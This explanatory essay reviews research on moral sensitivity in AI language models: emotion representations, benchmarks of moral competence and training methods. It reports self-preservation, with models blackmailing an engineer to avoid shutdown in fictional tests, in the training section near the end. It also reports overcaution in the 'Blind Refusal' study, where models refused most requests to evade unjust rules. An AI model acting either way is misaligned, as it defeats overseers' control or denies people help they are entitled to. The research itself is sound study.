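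Fu tested the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT with several moral questions. In one, worded like the trolley problem, a kindergarten teacher with a single sweet could give it to one child or to five children in another room. ChatGPT advised the teacher on how to be fair to all six, instead of treating the question as a choice between saving one and saving five. In answer to another question, it identified plagiarism as dishonest and suggested retracting the paper and apologising. Fu concludes that the model can acquire and apply moral norms, although neither its basic design nor its training to predict text is specific to morality.

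These examples are good evidence that the model can identify relevant norms, but weaker evidence of motivation, because advising a user to apologise requires no sacrifice from the model. The examples are also few and fairly familiar, though much more capable models have since appeared.

Even if we accept Fu's description of the model, it doesn't follow that humans lack an innate moral faculty, just as the existence of aeroplanes doesn't show that birds fly without flapping their wings. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about children, and a young child hears tens of millions of words, while developers train large models on trillions. Fu acknowledges that models need far more text than children do. People also wrote that text, so if they had a moral faculty, its products would appear throughout the training data.

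Language models count against the claim that nothing could become morally sensitive without an innate system dedicated to morality. They also make it more plausible that ordinary talk contains enough information to teach moral distinctions. To make the argument more relevant to children, researchers could train a model on only as much speech as a child hears and test whether it distinguishes accidents from deliberate harm. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because children also learn by watching and playing.

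### Concepts and situations

Suppose Ruth's company gives a language model access to its messages, calendar and rotas, and asks it to check her plans. If she made her promise to Sam by email, the model can take the propositional route by finding the email, classing what she wrote as a promise and comparing it with the rota. According to the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that models lack practical judgement but have a functional equivalent, which lets them form maxims (Kant's term for the principles behind actions) that take morally important facts into account. A system that can do this can overcome Anscombe's problem of choosing how to describe an action, at least in ordinary cases.

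If Ruth made the promise in a corridor, the model has nothing to find. Missing information is an even greater problem on the situational route. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, offers a notation that helps to locate it:

*a* = π(*x*, *ĉ*)

Here *x* is the system's internal state, *ĉ* is its estimate of the context, and π is the policy that turns these into an action, *a*. Two systems with the same policy can act differently because one has estimated the context more accurately. For Zare, practical wisdom is partly a matter of how well a system forms *ĉ* from the situation.

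Two AI assistants could both have a policy of warning their user, Ruth, when a meeting leaves out someone with a stake in it. When a colleague isn't invited, one assistant checks old messages and works out that the colleague opposes the new rota and so has a stake in the meeting. The other assumes the invitation list is complete. In most months Ruth invites everyone, so the assistants behave identically and their behaviour doesn't show which is more morally sensitive.

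Models have some advantages on this route. They can compare every name on two lists without rushing to finish before a holiday. Their attention mechanism also calculates how much each part of a text should affect the processing of another. But it works only on what is in the input, whereas Ruth can look up from her notes and see Sam's face. Cameras and microphones could supply some of what the text leaves out. Models already identify what matters in short written cases very well, but Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done most of what moral sensitivity requires.

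### Emotion representations in AI models

A model can write that it feels uneasy about Sam, but this is poor evidence that it does, because it learnt to write from people who have such feelings. Researchers have therefore studied what happens inside models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations.

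Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to identify emotions from the activations of ten models processing 6,800 short accounts, whose writers had reported what they felt. Accuracy rose until around the middle layers and then improved little. When the researchers copied activations at those layers from one account into the processing of another, the model often gave the first account's emotion as its answer. When they strengthened the smallest model's representation of the writer's responsibility for an event, its answer moved from sadness towards guilt, as psychological theories of emotion would predict.

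The models in that study were inferring what someone else felt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, instead examined how a model produces emotional text. They had a small model respond to everyday events in six emotional tones, and found a direction in its activations for each emotion. Pushing the activations in that direction produced the intended emotion in about 91 per cent of new cases, without any instruction to express it. Adjusting particular components of the network raised this to 99.65 per cent. Switching off two to four of the most important neurons in each layer sharply weakened the model's representation of an emotion. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations are consistent across languages.

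These results show that the representations affect what models write, but leave open where they come from. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied Gemma 2 27B in its base form, which has learnt to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude wrote 205,200 stories for the study, each depicting one of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran them through Gemma and calculated a vector for each emotion:

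vector for an emotion = average activations for its stories − average activations for all 171 emotions

The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were, and this difference correlated at 0.72 with human ratings. Part of the pattern already appeared in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to words before it processes their context, where the correlation was 0.48. Single words therefore accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52 per cent later in processing. The second main difference, how agitated or calm the emotions were, depended much less on single words. It correlated with human ratings at 0.67, but only under some conditions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as a firm result.

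None of this shows that a model feels anything. Zare argues that a model could learn the relations between fear, anger and joy from human writing without having emotions. Changing its representation of anger would still change its output, because it uses the concept of anger to predict what angry people write. Wang and colleagues say that emotions in models are not "mere surface reflections of training data", but predicting emotional text may itself require a stable internal mechanism. Hollowell's finding about single words fits Zare's explanation well.

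Representing an emotion is also different from recognising something through one. A model that represents Sam as upset has done something like perspective-taking, whereas Ruth's own unease alerts her to his silence. The experiments on inferring and expressing emotion did not test whether models have any state that alerts them in this way.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding pride or fear to the same moral situation moved a model's rating of how acceptable it was in opposite directions. Of the seven models tested, smaller ones shifted more. An emotion that changes a verdict may be interfering with it, as incidental disgust might in people, but a person's fear can also be a good reason to judge an act differently.

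A better experiment would weaken a model's emotion representations while it read a version of Ruth's meeting that didn't name anyone's feelings. If the model then overlooked Sam's silence but still noticed the broken promise, it would have something that served the same function as the affective route, whether or not it felt anything.

Zare would still deny that such a state was the model's own emotion, because nothing would be at stake for it. A model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its battery is low, but a robot with a flat battery stops. Zare thinks an emotion belongs to an agent only if it is tied to conditions that affect whether the agent can keep functioning. That is plausible for fear, which is often about danger to oneself, but less so for Ruth's unease, which is about Sam. A robot that worried about its battery might be no better at noticing him. Zare accepts that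 a system with stakes of its own could still have bad values.

### Choosing suitable tasks

Graff suggests that artificial moral agents might be suitable for decisions that belong to public morality, where personal relationships matter less, and in which we don't want officials to use discretion. His example is disaster triage, in which hospitals often use checklists to decide whom to treat first. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a warning. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had made innocent administrative errors, and critics partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms instead of individual judgement.

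These tests suit systems that follow rules. For language models, a pluralist would ask which ways of recognising moral considerations a task needs and whether the system has the necessary information. A model could be very useful for finding broken commitments in a company's records, even though no finite list of rules says what counts as a promise. It would be less suited to sitting in on a meeting with a bereaved customer if it received only a transcript. In benefit cases, a model might recognise an innocent mistake that a checklist would treat as fraud, if it could see the parent's explanation.

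A machine's ability to recognise moral considerations may not be enough to justify leaving a moral decision to it. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that relationships and responsibility can be reasons to require a human to decide, even if an artificial agent without consciousness met all the usual criteria for moral agency.

### Whether AI refutes sentimentalism

Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. Such a system would count against Hutcheson's view if he meant that nothing without feelings could detect moral qualities. A sentimentalist could reply that the system gets its sensitivity from people who have feelings. Similarly, someone deaf from birth could learn from reviews which pianists are good, but those reviews exist only because other people can hear.

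This reply is strongest for familiar cases. To test it further, researchers could train a model only on writing from a slave-owning society like the one in which Mark Twain grew up, and ask it about slavery. Its answers might repeat that slavery was acceptable and show nothing like the young Twain's sense that something was wrong. Or they might cite the same writers' condemnations of cruelty and descriptions of enslaved parents weeping for their children. The model would then have recognised a consideration that most of the writers denied, but it would still have relied on descriptions of what people felt.

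*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on another kind of case, harmless acts that most people strongly condemn. Such cases can't by themselves settle whether a model is morally sensitive, because it could have learnt to condemn the acts from people who felt disgust, or to permit them from people who argued that harmless acts are permissible.

Even if the sentimentalist is right that models borrow their ability to recognise moral considerations from people with feelings, people borrow it too. A child may learn from her father's anger that she mustn't tease the dog, and later apply the rule calmly. A borrowed ability is still an ability, so the sentimentalist can no longer claim that recognising a moral consideration always requires a feeling in whoever recognises it. The sentimentalist can still claim that nobody would have had moral concepts to pass on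 if nobody had ever felt anything. The existence of language models can't refute this, because they all learn from people.

They can't refute the "making" view of feeling either. A laboratory instrument can measure how hot a chilli is from its chemistry, without tasting it, although chillies are hot only because of how they affect people. A model might likewise detect moral considerations that depend on what suitable people would feel.

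Lazar also asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if models' moral judgements turned out to depend on something like emotions. It would gain a little, because this would show that a system can use such states to make moral judgements. But people often describe wrongdoing in terms of anger, guilt and disgust, so a model that learns to predict their writing would probably connect wrongdoing with those emotions even if human moral judgement didn't depend on feeling.

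## Testing and training moral sensitivity in AI models

Suppose Ruth shows a language model her messages and the new rota, and it advises her to check that she isn't breaking any promises. This is good advice, and the model may have given it after comparing what she told Sam with the rota. But it may instead add the same line to every reply about staffing, in which case the advice is no evidence that it noticed anything about Sam.

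### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Ruth showed performance without competence when the scheduling software crashed and she kept her promise by accident.

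How a model reaches its moral decisions matters most when it is given a new kind of case. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. A record of acceptable decisions would be less reassuring if the model had reached them by copying the wording of similar cases.

According to Freire and colleagues, Haas's team identifies three obstacles to measuring competence. The first, the "facsimile problem", is that a model's answers can look the same whether it reasons about a case or only reproduces patterns from its training data. The second is that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, which a model has to separate from irrelevant facts. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so a single answer may not reflect a stable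 view.

Many older tests avoid these obstacles by checking only whether a model's verdict matches what most people say. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) finds that existing evaluations focus mainly on such matches. A matching verdict is weak evidence of moral sensitivity. Similarly, a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would not be good at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

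### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested five abilities separately: naming the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and saying what else one would need to know. They compared six models with members of the public. Other members of the public then read pairs of answers and chose the better one for each ability.

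The first experiment used twelve cases from published research, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. Four of the six models did better than people at naming the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities.

For the second experiment, the researchers took twelve cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than people at naming the relevant features. The researchers report each result as a score, β, from which one can work out how often judges would prefer the model's answer to a person's:

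probability of preferring the model = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had the best score in the first experiment, 0.33, which corresponds to a preference for the model 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst score in the second, −0.35, which corresponds to a preference rate of 41 per cent.

Published cases are easier because they leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end by asking what someone should do. A typical published version of Ruth's case would be: "A manager is about to break a promise to an employee. Should she go ahead?" This version states the promise outright, but Ruth has to find it among messages about the projector and the biscuits.

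However, the new cases were also unfamiliar. Models had probably read many discussions of the Heinz dilemma, so they may have lost their advantage because they couldn't rely on memory rather than because the details distracted them. The human answers were also better than average, since the researchers chose the best one for each case.

The judges are another source of doubt. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment, and their answers did not score significantly better than other people's. Philosophers may be no more sensitive than anyone else, or the judges may not have recognised the better answers. Someone who hasn't noticed a moral consideration is unlikely to credit an answer that mentions it.

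### Comparing answers with and without distractions

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, found a way to do without judges. They reasoned that if a distraction doesn't change what matters in a case, a morally sensitive model should name the same features with or without it. Their July 2026 study worked as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, set in contexts from close relationships to dealings with outsiders. The researchers selected 1,000 of them.
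2. They produced noisy versions of each case by putting an unrelated emotional or neutral story before it, adding irrelevant details to it, or placing it after an unrelated chat.
3. Eight models listed all the morally relevant features they could find in each version.
4. A separate program turned the wording of the features into long lists of numbers that represent meaning. Similar meanings produce similar numbers, and a measure called cosine similarity gives identical ones a score of 1.
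5. For each feature on one list, the researchers found the most similar feature on the other list, and then averaged these scores.

In symbols, the similarity of list *A* to list *B* is:

sim(*A*, *B*) = average, over each feature *a* in *A*, of the highest cos(*a*, *b*) for any *b* in *B*

To determine what counts as a low score, the researchers also calculated each model's similarity for pairs of unrelated cases and used this as a floor. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69.

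With distractions, the eight models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model scored well above its floor in every condition. A much smaller and weaker model scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. The number of features often changed, but the researchers think this was mainly because models divided the same content differently.

These results replace the 2025 finding as evidence about distraction, because they come from far more cases and from newer models. But a model's answers can be stable and still be wrong. A model that named the rota's font and overlooked the promise would pass if it did so both times. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a model could pass by giving generic answers. The floor partly guards against generic answers, since a model that listed "fairness, harm and respect" for every case would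 also get a high score for unrelated cases. But it doesn't help detect a model that consistently misses the same kind of feature.

An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ruth's case. With a distraction added, it still lists nine of them, each with a similarity of 0.88, but omits Sam's silence. The closest match to that feature on the new list scores only 0.60. The average is (9 × 0.88 + 0.60) / 10, or about 0.85, which is as high as the real models' scores. If the model omitted five features, the average would still be 0.74, above every floor. A stricter standard would be the similarity between two lists that a model produces for the same case without a distraction.

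The cases were easier in one respect than those in the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, where the researchers had removed morally loaded words. Here, they rejected cases with too little moral vocabulary and favoured the clearest examples of each moral concern. The study is therefore good evidence that distractions don't stop recent models from finding clearly described features, but weaker evidence that they would find a feature nobody had described in moral terms. Lazar, one of the researchers, says that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", but accepts that the test may not be demanding enough.

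A distraction could also affect a model's judgement without changing the features it lists. Shaw and collaborators, whose emotional stories the study reused, had found that such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. They tested judgements rather than lists, so both findings could be right. A person in a bad mood may notice everything that matters about a colleague's mistake and still judge it too harshly.

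### Changing a fact that matters

A morally sensitive agent should also respond when something relevant changes. If Sam tells Ruth that he would now welcome weekend work, a good adviser should stop treating her promise as a reason against the rota. A model that listed the same features before and after this news would give stable answers, but its second answer would be wrong.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this kind of change in 22 models. They started with dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. They then made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". For each change, they calculated:

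shift = probability of breaking the rule in the changed case − probability in the original case

To estimate each probability, they asked a model about the same case 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options.

Almost all the models became more willing to break the rule when the cases were changed, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8). Models that agreed with people about the original cases did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

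It is hard to say which of these shifts were improvements. Many of the benefits were already implied in the original case, so a model that had fully considered them would have had little reason to change its answer. A model that did change its answer might have overlooked them at first, or treated the new wording as a hint about which answer the user wanted. The relationship changes are even harder to interpret, because a model has no family and must imagine being someone who does. All the changes favoured breaking the rule, and the researchers didn't include irrelevant additions for comparison, so a model that was easily swayed by any extra text on one side would have produced similar results.

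A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could add an irrelevant fact to one copy of a case and a relevant fact of about the same length to another. A sensitive model would change its list of considerations only for the relevant fact. People would still have to decide which facts were relevant, but they could agree much more easily about one added fact than about everything that matters in a case.

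Lazar describes another way to test whether a model understands how features matter, which doesn't require researchers to decide exactly how much each one matters. His team wrote sets of seven statements in which one important feature increased step by step. A set about broken promises might run from one promised free weekend to seven. Models put these statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. They then chose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A model with coherent preferences should choose the statement more often as the feature increases. The best models met this standard only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a model trained only to predict text. A model can therefore recognise that breaking a promise about seven weekends is worse than breaking one about a single weekend, but still weigh the two inconsistently against something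 else.

### Scoring models against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) tests correctness more directly. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of criteria that philosophers wrote for a good analysis, such as identifying a particular consideration. An automated judge checks whether a model's analysis meets each criterion. Even strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, after weighting for importance. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), introducing the test to a wider audience in *MoReBench*, wrote that language models "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them".

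Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this comparison was unfair. The philosophers were listing everything a good answer might mention, while the models were writing one answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write criteria too, and checked how much of the philosophers' content these lists covered in 100 cases. Here are five of the seven models:

| Model | Score for its own analysis | Philosophers' criteria covered by its list |
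|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The first three were leading models, and the last two are small enough to run on a laptop. Across all seven models, the average gap between large and small ones shrank from about 15 points to about 3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most moral considerations and mainly need help organising them.

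The small models' success could also mean that the list-writing task is too easy. A list can meet many criteria just by being long, and it loses no marks for irrelevant points. Kant's "fantastically virtuous" person, who finds a duty in everything, would score very highly. To rule this out, researchers could check how many criteria a model's list would meet for an unrelated case, as Kilov's team did to set its floors.

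In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers had many points of their own, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers raised. But 2,559 of the models' points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, and another 829 were about acknowledging uncertainty. These points are good advice about how to reason, but they don't identify moral considerations in the case. For consequences, duties, rights and role obligations, the totals were nearly equal, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers, so each side still missed considerations that the other found.

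Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding because they combined several requirements or were tied to one line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's own instructions. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria to make them more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Making a criterion more general is fair if it required a particular phrase. But moral sensitivity includes recognising how a feature matters, and a specific criterion may be the only way to test that. For example, "Mentions the promise to Sam" is easier to meet than "Explains that Sam has already made plans because of the promise". The easier criteria also hardly distinguished between a small model, which scored 89.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 90.2 per cent.

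*Position* (2026) argues that researchers have made progress in testing whether models share human moral priorities, but have neglected to test whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. For example, a model may rank promise-keeping highly and still not recognise that a rota breaks a promise.

### Noticing what matters in first-person video

Written cases leave out most of what Ruth sees in a meeting. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore used video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. For each of 190 clips, annotators recorded the visible facts, the reasons those facts supported and several reasonable things the wearer could do next. The researchers gave twelve models still frames covering about five seconds and asked them to suggest actions and justify them. They also had a model annotate another 1,230 clips.

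The overall score combines three others, each between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*A* × *F* × *S*)^(1/3)

*A* measures how well the model's suggested actions match the annotators', *F* how well it identifies the visible facts, and *S* how well it connects the right facts and reasons to each action. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, a model can't make up for missing the facts by guessing sensible actions. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the twelve models, at 0.385. Of its three component scores, facts was the highest (0.42), followed by connections (0.38) and actions (0.37).

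In one clip of a badminton game, the person wearing the camera has picked up the shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. One model predicted that the wearer would serve it over the net. The model recognised the game but missed that the wearer was handing the shuttlecock over. In Endsley's terms, it noticed the elements of the situation without understanding how they fitted together.

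A model can suggest a reasonable action that the annotators didn't list, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.385 doesn't mean that it is 38.5 per cent competent. When three people each chose an action for 30 of the clips, their average match with the annotations was 0.257. With the simplest instructions, models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the same measure for the full set of clips. Because the people answered under different conditions, these results don't show that models are better, but they do show that a low score is weak evidence of poor judgement.

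The study is a useful step towards testing the situational route, but many of the clips concern safety, coordination or manners rather than serious moral questions. Still frames also omit tone of voice, and five seconds is too short to show, for example, that a talkative colleague has been quiet all morning.

### Recognising a bad rule and still refusing to help

None of these tests establishes whether a model acts on what it recognises. Lazar calls recognising and understanding reasons "analytical" competence, and being disposed to act on them "practical" competence. A person with analytical but not practical competence might see that the rota is unfair and send it out anyway.

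Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found a similar gap in models. They wrote requests from users who wanted help getting round a rule. In most cases the rule didn't deserve obedience, because whoever imposed it had no authority, because it was unjust or unfairly applied, or because the user had a good reason for an exception. One such request came from a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. The researchers screened out cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. As a control, they included requests to evade fair rules.

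Across 18 versions of models from seven families, the models refused or avoided helping with 75.4 per cent of the requests about bad rules. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for fair rules. The published percentages imply the following breakdown for bad rules:

| | Discussed the problem with the rule | Did not discuss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
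| Helped | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Did not help | 43% | 33% | 75% |

The models discussed the problem in about 61 per cent of the cases where they helped and 57 per cent of those where they didn't, so discussing it made little difference to whether they helped. In the 33 per cent of cases where they neither discussed the problem nor helped, they may have failed to recognise it, although a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it.

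The 43 per cent are better evidence of a gap between recognition and action, but not all of these refusals were mistakes. The automated judge counted a model as discussing the problem if it treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, even if it then defended the rule. Human reviewers also found that the judge applied this standard too generously. Some refusals might also have been meant to keep the user out of legal trouble. But models still failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the requests that required no independently dangerous information, so concern about misuse doesn't explain the whole pattern.

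More helpful models weren't necessarily more discerning. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of requests to evade bad rules but also with 33.5 per cent of requests to evade fair ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 10.8 per cent of requests to evade bad rules. Gemini and Claude models distinguished best between the two kinds of rule. Lazar attributes the refusals to the training that models receive after they have learnt to predict text, not to a lack of ability. The models often discussed what was wrong with the rules, which supports this explanation.

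### Which routes the tests cover

Most of these tests rely on the propositional route, because a model has to apply moral concepts to a written description:

| What models had to do | Route it mainly tests | What it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Name features among irrelevant details | Propositional, partly situational | Whether the judges missed anything |
| Name features with and without distractions | Propositional, partly situational | Whether the features are correct |
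| Choose an action after a change in the case | Propositional | Whether the size of the change is right |
| Meet or write philosophers' criteria | Propositional | Noticing features nobody has described |
| Suggest and justify actions from video | Situational | Tone of voice and longer histories |
| Respond to a request to evade a rule | Propositional, then action | Recognition the model doesn't mention |

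None of them tests the affective route, because a model can respond to the emotional language in vivid descriptions of suffering and unrelated emotional stories by applying learned information about suffering.

When researchers ask a model to list moral features, they also tell it what to look for. As with the dental students, such a test measures how well the model interprets a moral problem but not whether it would notice one while doing something else. The requests about bad rules are closer to ordinary use, since the users ask for practical help and nobody tells the model to look for a moral issue. But the users explain what is wrong with the rule, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

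For a more realistic test, researchers could ask a model to book Ruth's meeting room, give it access to her messages and calendar, and see whether it mentions the missing colleague. They would also need to include many ordinary invitations, because a model that queried every absence would catch this one but soon become a nuisance. Lazar similarly suggests taking records of real work by AI agents in which something morally relevant happened, having people identify it, and seeing whether a model can do so by itself.

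The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released more capable ones. These later models are probably at least as good at finding moral considerations in text. Their responses to bad rules are harder to predict, because refusals seem to depend more on training choices than on ability.

### Training models to give reasons

Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later compared ways of training older Claude models not to behave this way.

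The most obvious way to improve a model's moral sensitivity is to train it on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test. This improved the model's results on the test but not on separate checks of its behaviour. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

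Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, but adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses reduced it to 3 per cent. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ethical advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of training material that imitated the test.

These results fit Hills's view that moral understanding includes being able to apply a reason to a similar case. A model that learns only which response to give is rather like Ruth when she invites the whole team on the one afternoon the objector is away. The ethical advice was about other people's problems, but it also changed the model's own behaviour, which suggests that learning about moral reasons can improve practical competence too.

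But a lower rate of blackmail doesn't show that the model became more morally sensitive. Before training, it could probably have said that blackmail was wrong if asked. Training may have made it more likely to notice this consideration during a task, or to give it more weight once noticed. To find out, researchers could have the model list the considerations in each dilemma before and after training. If the lists stayed the same while the behaviour improved, training would have affected judgement or motivation instead of recognition.

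It is also unclear whether such improvements would survive later training. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which covers ten kinds of failure, Anthropic says it did not test whether improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Adjusting sensitivity directly

Researchers can also change how a model responds without retraining it. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the activations of a small Llama model as it read a dilemma and then a version with, say, more vivid suffering. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas to find a direction associated with that kind of change. They gave more weight to the dilemmas in which the change had influenced the model most. They could then strengthen or weaken the model's response:

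new activations = old activations + α × direction

With a positive α, vivid suffering made the model even more likely to break the rule. As α became more negative, this effect disappeared and then reversed. The adjustment lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls its response to such changes. But the method makes the model respond more or less to a whole kind of change, whether or not it should. If Ruth drank so much coffee that every silence worried her, she would notice Sam's distress more often, but she would also worry about people who were just reading. To improve her sensitivity, she would have to respond more to silence caused by distress and less to the silence of someone reading.

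### Training one route at a time

Researchers could also train models on the tests themselves. Li's team has begun to train models on annotated video, and Lazar reports promising early signs. He also suggests using models' lists of criteria to train them to write better analyses. Both methods could teach useful skills, but researchers would need to check the results with a different kind of material, because a model that has practised listing moral features may get better at writing lists without noticing more in a meeting.

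AI models also make it easier to find out whether training one route improves the others. In an experiment on people, the groups differ before training begins, and participants can't unlearn a skill to start again. Researchers can instead take identical copies of a model, train each on a different route, and then test every copy on all the routes. The results wouldn't settle whether people recognise moral considerations by separate mechanisms, though, because a model that learnt from human writing might combine or separate these abilities differently from people.
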